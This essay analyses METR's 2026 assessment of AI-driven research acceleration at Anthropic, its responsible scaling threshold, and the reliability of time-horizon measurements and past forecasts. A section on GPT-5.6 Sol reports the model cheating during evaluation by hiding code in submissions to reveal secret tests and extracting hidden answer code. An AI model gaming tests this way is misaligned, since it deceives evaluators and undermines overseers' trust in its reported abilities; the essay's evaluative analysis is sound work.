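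METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a rather slow stretch before late 2025, which would make a later return to normal look like acceleration. The policy's threshold compares current progress with the fastest extended period before AI helped much, but METR's baseline may have been slower than that.

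The estimate has risen with new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, gave a figure of at least 1.5 in late September. A later card, for a Haiku model, gave about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. He notes that with public models alone, someone could still have argued that there had been a single jump, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and no lasting change in speed.

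METR also thought that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal Slack polls, employees put their own speedup from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though it is close to Cotra's estimate of ten. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life".

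Read strictly, the policy requires Anthropic's progress to be double both its historical pace and the pace it would expect without AI. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the historical pace. Actual progress is then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times what Anthropic would expect without AI, which falls short of the second requirement. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times its historical pace to cross the threshold. That is within the range that would not surprise METR, but well above its central estimate. Cotra compares progress only with the historical pace, and she concluded the day after the study came out that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

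### The redacted evidence

Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might still be unsure.

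According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. This is one of METR's most worrying findings, and it bears directly on the policy's last condition, that the trend should seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The redactions especially weaken this finding because outsiders cannot see the analysis of the bottlenecks.

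Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's defense is partly reasonable, because a detailed public account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help its competitors do the same, and a report warning about acceleration should not add to it. But the same details are commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

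Most of the public heard a single number. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes METR's judgment, and a threshold is supposed to make a complicated measurement usable by simplifying it in this way. But the threshold is a doubling, so "around twice" doesn't show whether Anthropic crossed it.

### The filings of November

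Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to disclose business risks to investors. It wrote in its registration statement, which became public in the first week of November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three months earlier, it had told the public that it had not yet met it.

On November 10, Anthropic determined that the threshold was met, based on models it expected to have in the future. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it introduced the same month, it did not count that model as having crossed the threshold.

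Both statements can be true because of the words "observe or expect". A company that expects its next models to double the rate of progress can declare the threshold met before any existing model qualifies. This is a sensible design for an early warning, since a rule that waited for observed progress would always be late, but it makes the result harder to understand. A reader checking in November 2026 whether Anthropic's AI has crossed the line would find "yes" in the determination and "no" in the newest system card.

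### What crossing the threshold required

The 2023 policy required a pause if Anthropic reached a new level without the matching safeguards. The 2026 policy has no such general rule. For automated research, Anthropic plans to take several steps regardless of what its competitors do, including ambitious security research projects, complete logs of its critical AI development work, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, and Risk Reports with outside review. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that even a state-backed team or a malicious employee could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone.

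The firmest duties depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which the policy defines as a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside organization must review the full version. Anthropic must also delay development or deployment in two situations:

- It has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
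- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It must then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither situation is likely in a close race. The first requires Anthropic to be sure that it is well ahead, and the second that all its rivals are careful. If one competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

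The November 10 determination had few immediate consequences under the policy. It concerned expected models, and Anthropic did not count Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold, so the duty to get an outside review would begin only with a later report on a model that had. The policy did not require the company to stop training.

Anthropic did some things it was not obliged to do. It gave METR the private version of the August report to review, although it judged that it had not crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing a lot of new information in the August report that it could have withheld. The eleven-week study also went beyond the policy.

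### How well the threshold worked

Of the four requirements, the definition was weakest on uncertain readings, for which it had no rule. We can use METR's main estimate to calculate roughly what such a rule would have done. If 1.9 is the middle of the distribution and the upper half is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval up to 2.8 implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold under a "more likely than not" rule, but it would have crossed comfortably under the 20% rule that follows from treating a missed crossing as four times as bad as a false one. Its private estimate in August would probably have been enough under the 20% rule too, so the choice of rule made more difference than eleven weeks of measurement.

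Anthropic also controlled almost every step. It chose the quantity, built the index, revised the definition twice in 2026, took the measurements and decided what they meant. The July revision probably did not change the outcome, since it excluded only cases where overall progress was steady or slowing, and Anthropic's progress had sped up. But the company was free to make that change four months before METR published a different verdict, and it can revise the definition again.

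METR's involvement only partly corrected this. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and its access allowed outsiders to learn that the public and private versions of the August report differed. But METR depended on Anthropic's permission, and midway through the study Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

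The signal also came late. METR dates the faster pace to October 2025, thirteen months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a change in slope takes months to detect. If the growth of Epoch AI's index suddenly doubled from 14 points a year, the best score would take more than three months to rise 4 points above the old trend line, and 4 points is about the width of the uncertainty interval for a single model.

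Reporting procedures add further delay. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with an extra analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. METR's finding about the July 15 models became public sixteen weeks after that date. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, it made about seven months of progress at the old pace in those sixteen weeks. The faster AI develops, the more progress happens between the crossing of a threshold and its announcement, so a threshold on acceleration lags furthest behind when a warning matters most.

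The word "expect" is the best remedy in the policy because it lets a forecast set off the alarm, but it also lets Anthropic choose when that happens. A forecast about unreleased models is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic can redact both.

Even so, Anthropic would probably have said much less without the threshold. It had committed to a number in July, so in August it had to write down whether it had reached that number, and in private it had to record that it might have. METR could then compare the two versions and publish the difference. Once the company was selling shares, investors might consider the threshold important, and US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a registration statement. The phrase "may imminently meet" is vague, but it appeared in a document that Anthropic's lawyers had to defend. No accident had prompted the statement,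 and no single model had shocked anyone into asking for it.

This is more than a trend line alone had achieved. People could see a steeper curve in 2026 and still disagree about whether it was steep enough to matter, but Anthropic had specified in advance what would count as steep enough. The threshold produced a dated admission, but the policy attached few consequences to it and no other developer had agreed to act on it, so people still had to decide afterward how to respond.

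## Whether the measurements hold for the strongest models

A threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. If two governments agree to act at a 160-hour time horizon, they need METR to tell a 160-hour model from a 60-hour one, which METR could not do for most of 2026. Critics also argue that the curve's units are uneven, that its tasks are unlike real work, and that it leaves out the best models.

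Some measurement errors do little harm to a forecast. If METR overstates every horizon by the same factor, every predicted date is too early by the same number of months. An error that grows with the length of the task is worse, because it also changes the slope of the trend.

### Is every doubling the same size?

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. Under METR's formula they are, because each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for AI barely increases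 as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so models needed much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder, can make a small improvement look large. Suppose that all tasks between 3 and 30 minutes were equally hard. Raising a model's success rate on them from 49% to 51% would move its horizon from under 3 minutes to over 30, which is more than three doublings. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the progress that the chart shows just after GPT-4 probably came from small improvements.

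This flaw mostly affects older models. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's. Nguyen and Fithian also accept that horizons have grown exponentially, and point out that release dates aren't used to estimate them. That point answers *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, which argues that the straight line follows almost automatically from the logistic formula because any model that solves one more task will stay on the trend. The formula turns extra solved tasks into a longer horizon, but it doesn't determine how many months developers need to build a model that solves them.

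Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in "General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis", an August 2026 post that Nguyen and Fithian cite. We can check that inches are equal by laying the same ruler down twice, but we can't do this with ability, so the spacing of the scale is partly a choice. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, and neither shape is the true one. A threshold can still work, because it only requires that models above it are more capable than models below it.

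Extrapolation requires more than a correct ranking. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly linear relationship should continue past 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length would make the horizon jump, and a stretch where difficulty rises steeply would make it stall even as models kept improving.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra observes that a team can easily divide up a month-long project, but not the debugging of a single failing test. Most year-long software projects may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months.

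*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao compared a task with a version that had twice as many steps. The first steps were the same in both versions, but the models did worse on them in the longer version every time. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that a long task can be harder than its parts. Zhao also proves that a horizon curve like GPT-5's is compatible with a risk of failure that rises, falls or stays constant as a task goes on, so METR's curve alone can't show which is happening.

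Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR’s existing data. The models fitted equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to measure the model's horizon, because the failures set the upper limit. In early 2026, none of its tasks took people more than 30 hours, and only five took 16 hours or longer. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, which would take 13 months at the fastest recent rate of progress and nearly two years at the long-run rate.

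Running the model again on the same tasks helps little, because a model tends to solve a given task either every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. METR therefore needs more long tasks, and these are expensive. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

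In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR's Alexander Barry examined how much the results depend on the analysis. He altered Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. METR's formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so occasional failures on such tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length.

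The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

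Errors in the human times also matter most at the top of the range. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably the most exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most reasonable alternative estimates fall inside METR's published intervals, but only because those intervals are so wide.

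METR soon stopped giving exact figures for the best models. In March it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR considered measurements at this level too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolations. The longer tasks in its November update extended the measurable range to about a working week. At the latest doubling time, horizons would have grown nearly sixfold between Opus 4.6 in February and that update. METR had no precise measurement of the frontier for most of that period.

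### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and met a problem that more long tasks would not have solved. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed part of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

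The result depended on how METR scored these runs, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that leaving out the cheating runs discards results from some of the most informative tasks.

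Our two governments with the 160-hour threshold would not have known whether Sol had crossed it. The first rule puts Sol far below the line, the third puts it well above, and the second gives an interval that contains the line. They could have agreed beforehand to follow METR's usual rule, but it is a poor rule for a warning because it would have put Sol level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and suggested that progress had stopped. People worried about AI would want to know that a model can break into a hidden test suite, even though doing so doesn't show that it can do the assigned work.

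Cheating also makes the horizon depend partly on the model's behavior as well as its ability. METR thinks the instructions it gives a model can affect how often the model cheats. A developer could then change a model's horizon by making the model more honest but no more capable. When the horizon is used as a warning, I think METR should publish both extremes and treat a wide gap between them as a reason for concern.

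### How much the tasks resemble real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, that the curve provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. In METR's original study, no model solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also objects to how METR measured the time people take to complete the tasks. METR recruited people largely through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

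He also found that about a third of the task families he could identify had public solutions, which models might have memorized. Barry's test with private tasks is somewhat reassuring, because most models did about as well without the public tasks. But METR counts only about 15% of its tasks as public, so the test may not address all of Witkin's concern.

Witkin argues that METR's human times may be inflated more for long tasks than for short ones. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's recruits did, while nobody can do a very short task much faster. If so, METR has overstated the longest horizons, and progress is slower than it looks. He is anticipating the usual reply that inflated human times raise every horizon by a similar factor and don't change the slope of the trend.

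The increase from 2 seconds to 12 hours since 2019 is 14.4 doublings. If the longest tasks really take a tenth of the recorded time and the shortest times are right, only 11.1 doublings remain, and the doubling time rises by 30%, from 196.5 days to about 255. The trend since 2023 would change more, because the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 12 hours is only 7.5 doublings. Losing 3.3 of them would lengthen the doubling time from 130.8 days to about 235. A tenfold error confined to long tasks could therefore explain most of the apparent speed-up. Witkin's evidence about the instructions makes it less likely that any error is confined to long tasks, because it implies that METR overstated the times of shorter tasks too.

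The chart could instead understate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, an ordinary engineer would need even longer for those tasks than METR recorded. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

A more direct approach is to look at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of task that their models complete 80% of the time inside the companies with horizons inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 1, 2026, he gets 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 177 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply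 internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The comparison has several weak points. METR did not measure the horizons on Naam's side, and its formula fits the 80% success rate poorly. As METR has acknowledged, a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a *shorter* 80% horizon. Moss found that these horizons could be off by about a factor of ten. Some of the gap may also come from whose working times are used. Maintainers of METR's own code were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors, so if the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff would need, a 33-fold gap shrinks to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of the internal tasks were, no model could reach 80%.

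Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If this holds up, it would matter more than the 33-fold gap, because a constant gap would only delay real-world ability, while a widening one would make METR's curve a bad guide to it. Four months is too short to establish this, since at the latest rate the horizon should only have a little more than doubled. The companies could settle the question by publishing the same measurement for several more quarters.

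METR itself has started to test less tidy work. In its November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment, two of which Newsroom America summarizes. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. Faisal reports the same weakness in judgment in OpenAI's own data.

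The first of these tasks is especially relevant to research acceleration, because a company can't hand its research over to AI that can't pick experiments worth running. A plausible reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer at once, and nobody can check a research direction that way. These results don't yet provide a trend, because if none of a model's designs are useful, nobody can tell whether the first useful one is three months or ten years away.

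The relevance problem therefore makes METR's curve more likely to give a warning too early than too late. If models learn to write software before they learn judgment, someone who prepares for automated research when horizons reach a month may have to wait for it. Preparing too early wastes some effort, and people may stop listening after a few false alarms, but an early warning still gives them time to prepare.

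### The models that the curve leaves out

METR's chart understates the capabilities of the strongest models when those models are unreleased, because it covers only public models. It also adds some public models late. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, but it appeared on the chart only in May.

If the delay were always the same, forecasters could allow for it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model four months ahead of the public frontier has a horizon a little more than twice as long. But a changing delay would distort the measured doubling time. Suppose companies release models two months after finishing them at the start of a year, but wait eight months by the end, because of safety tests or because they prefer to keep the best models for themselves. The public would see only six months' worth of progress in that year. The doubling time would appear to rise from 3.6 months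 to 7.2, roughly METR's original estimate, and people would wrongly conclude that AI had slowed down.

Leaving models off the chart is more serious than an error in the human times because AI speeds up AI research inside the companies first. A company can use a model for research without releasing it, so the models that do this work may be the ones left out.

Outside evaluators can partly fill the gap, but the companies control what they can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve what METR published. At Anthropic, METR dated models by when employees could use them, which removes the delay between internal use and public release from the curve, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Without regular measurements of this kind, a flat public curve is weak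 evidence that progress has slowed.

### Errors in months

It helps to convert these disagreements into time. An error by a factor of k shifts a predicted date by log₂(k) doubling times:

| Source of disagreement | Factor | Shift if horizons double every 3.6 months | Shift if they double every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with and without public tasks | 1.7 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
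| Code maintainers or outside contractors | 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 months | 15 to 27 months |
| Sol's cheating runs as failures or successes | 24 | 16 months | 30 months |
| Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work | 33 | 18 months | 33 months |

The shifts are much smaller than the factors suggest. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time barely changed, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%. A more extreme example is *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post that compares models with people's own success rates instead of a fixed 50%. Its horizons depend heavily on which people it uses for comparison, but a stronger human baseline moved its date for human-level performance only from early to late 2026. Its author thinks METR's fixed success rates understate progress, the opposite of Witkin's complaint.

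An error of 18 months makes little difference to a research program that needs ten years, because it should start now in any case. But a government that needs 12 months to prepare could miss the deadline.

The table leaves out the uneven scale and the unreleased models because nobody can express their effects as a constant factor. A flat stretch in the scale beyond 30 hours could bring month-long tasks within reach much sooner than the trend implies, and a growing release delay could hide the fact that models can already do them. Either could make the warning come too late, with no sign of the problem on the chart. The Sol measurement weakens the warning differently, because people can plan around a wide interval but can't act together on a threshold if they disagree about which runs to count.

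Governments that wanted to use a 160-hour threshold could fix some of this before any model came close to it. METR would need a published rule for handling cheating and tasks well beyond 160 hours, so that the strongest models still failed some of them. Developers would also have to let METR test models when their own staff start using them, which METR can't arrange by itself.

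## How well past extrapolations predicted what followed

A change in the trend can move a predicted date much further than a measurement error can, but forecasters can calculate only the effect of the measurement error. The best evidence on the risk of a trend change comes from forecasts that people wrote down before the results came in.

Few such forecasts exist, because METR first published its curve in March 2025. METR's own projection appeared that month in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra later made their own forecasts. The longest list of checkable predictions comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 and graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI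 Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, March 2025 | 12-hour horizon in November 2026 | about 40 hours |
| Greenblatt's fast case, early 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 16 hours in November 2026 | about 40 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 (likely range 15 to 40) | about 40 hours in November |
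| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*'s timelines model | three working weeks at 80% success at the end of 2026 | about one working week at 50% success in November |

The 40-hour figure is the "work week" that Faisal reports from METR's update of November 20, 2026. The 12-hour and 16-hour predictions come from applying the forecasters' doubling times to o3's 110 minutes and GPT-5's 137 minutes.

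Forecasts like these can go wrong because the forecaster starts from the wrong level, uses the wrong slope, or misjudges how the measured quantity relates to AGI or to a particular danger. The largest errors in forecasts of time horizons came mostly from using the wrong slope.

### The slope changed

In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind METR's original paper noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its publication. A seven-month doubling time would have produced 2.4-fold growth over that period. Sixfold growth means a doubling every three and a half months.

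METR's paper mentioned a faster trend in 2024–2025, with horizons doubling about every four months. Extending that trend from o3 gives 49 hours for November 2026, much closer to the measured 40 hours than the 12 hours from the long-run trend. METR treated the faster trend as less likely, which was reasonable because only a handful of models supported it at the time.

*The Customer Is the Builder*, the October 2026 paper on the economics of software, tests the older trend by fitting a line only to leading models released before February 2025, when coding agents arrived. It then compares that line with the eight leading models METR measured afterward. All eight were above the line, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted, which is about 13 months of extra progress at a seven-month doubling time. If each model independently had an even chance of being above the line,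 the chance that all eight would be is 1 in 256. But the models aren't independent, since a single lasting change in slope would lift them all. According to the paper, the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may also have affected the result.

The same paper fits a second line to models released since 2023, which gives a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154). This line reaches week-long tasks around December 2026, while a fit to all models since 2019 reaches them in November 2027. Both fits use only models released by April 2026, so their predictions for later months are real forecasts. GPT-6 Astra, which METR estimates can complete tasks of about a working week, was already public in September 2026. The date from the recent fit was therefore about three months too late, and the date from the longer fit about fourteen months too late.

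Fitting only recent models has worked better since 2025, but a forecaster who reacts to every recent model will also react to noise. For example, when GPT-5 fell short of the eight-hour horizon that had seemed possible by August 2025, Greenblatt predicted doublings of around 170 days for the next two years. That rate put week-long tasks in July 2027, at least ten months too late. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, so the original expectation was off by about six months, less than the cautious forecast that replaced it.

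### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

As of January 14, 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles.

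Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. AI agents had also used very precise specifications to write a web browser and a C compiler and port a large game, projects that would take people weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Her new guess for the horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours.

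With a few weeks of 2026 left, the January forecast looks more accurate than she thought, and the March one less accurate. METR's 40-hour estimate is at the top of her January range, and another five or six weeks of growth at the latest rate would bring it to about 50. Her January median was too low because she gave too much weight to the old growth rate. Her March guess probably started from too high a level. A rise from 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months would mean a doubling every two months, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that much of the rise could have been noise.

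Even this verdict depends on the measurement used. Naam criticizes an estimate that the best model of September 1 had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That estimate implies a 50% horizon several times as long, which would support Cotra's guess of over 100 hours. METR also changed its tasks between February and November, so its two figures may not be strictly comparable.

### Grading *AI 2027*

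In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by giving each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The project put the overall pace at about 0.65 and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The separate grades varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
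- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although the group doubted that any company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's.
- The speedup of AI research from AI was behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speedup was when the scenario began.

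The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published in April 2025, which contained a charting error. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating. A plain average of all 15 is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published every item in a spreadsheet and reported the charting error themselves.

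The scenario's forecasts got a good grade in February 2026 but looked too high by November. The model run that closely matched the horizons in the first year predicted a horizon of three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was one working week at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is always shorter. The likely reason for the gap is that the scenario's curve grows faster than exponentially. Ordinary exponential growth can match such a curve at first and then fall far behind, so early agreement is weak evidence that growth will be faster than exponential.

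### How a shorter doubling time reduces the notice

In April 2025, o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes, so month-long tasks of 167 hours were log₂(167 × 60 / 110), or about 6.5, doublings away. Suppose a government needed 24 months to prepare for them.

| Doubling time | Notice in April 2025 | Month-long tasks arrive | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 46 months | February 2029 | 22 months |
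| 3.6 months | 23 months | March 2027 | none; one month short |

The doubling time and the notice both fall by about half, which leaves no time to spare. A government that trusted the slower rate could reasonably have planned to start in February 2027. But counting forward from METR's November 2026 measurement puts the arrival of month-long tasks around July 2027, which would leave that government five months to do 24 months of work.

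The table assumes that each rate stays constant. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time itself will keep shrinking. Each doubling of the horizon takes a certain amount of research, and if every new model does more of that research, the next doubling arrives sooner. Suppose a doubling takes 3.6 months now and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Six doublings lead from a working week to 64 weeks, somewhat more than a working year. At a constant rate they would take 21.6 months. With the speedup they take

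3.6 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) ≈ 13.3 months

and the last of them takes only about five weeks. Someone who extrapolated the constant rate would expect eight more months than they would get. If the series went on forever, it would add up to 18 months, so the horizon would exceed any length within a year and a half. Some limit would presumably stop this first, but a straight line on a logarithmic chart gives no hint of it at all.

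The 20% is made up, and nobody knows the real figure. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which better models supply more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which produces better models. Davidson concluded from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before that better models supply much more labor than he had thought. The finding is also evidence against the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labor. But such a shortage could still matter later, and Davidson considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

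Slower growth in compute is one reason to expect longer doubling times. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the old pace would return in 2026 or 2027, but it had not returned by November.

### From a horizon to a date for AGI

The curve doesn't show what horizon is enough for AGI or automated AI research, so forecasters have to decide that themselves, with no past cases to learn from.

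*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of required horizon. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Over three months, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new measurements led him to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. METR's next data can show whether horizons double every four months, but not whether a one-year horizon is enough.

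Greenblatt's estimates leave an even longer period that nobody has measured. Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate research engineering about two years after models could do month-long tasks 80% of the time, and to automate all of AI research three months to a year and a half after that. The total of about two to three and a half years is larger than any error in the dates extrapolated from the slope.

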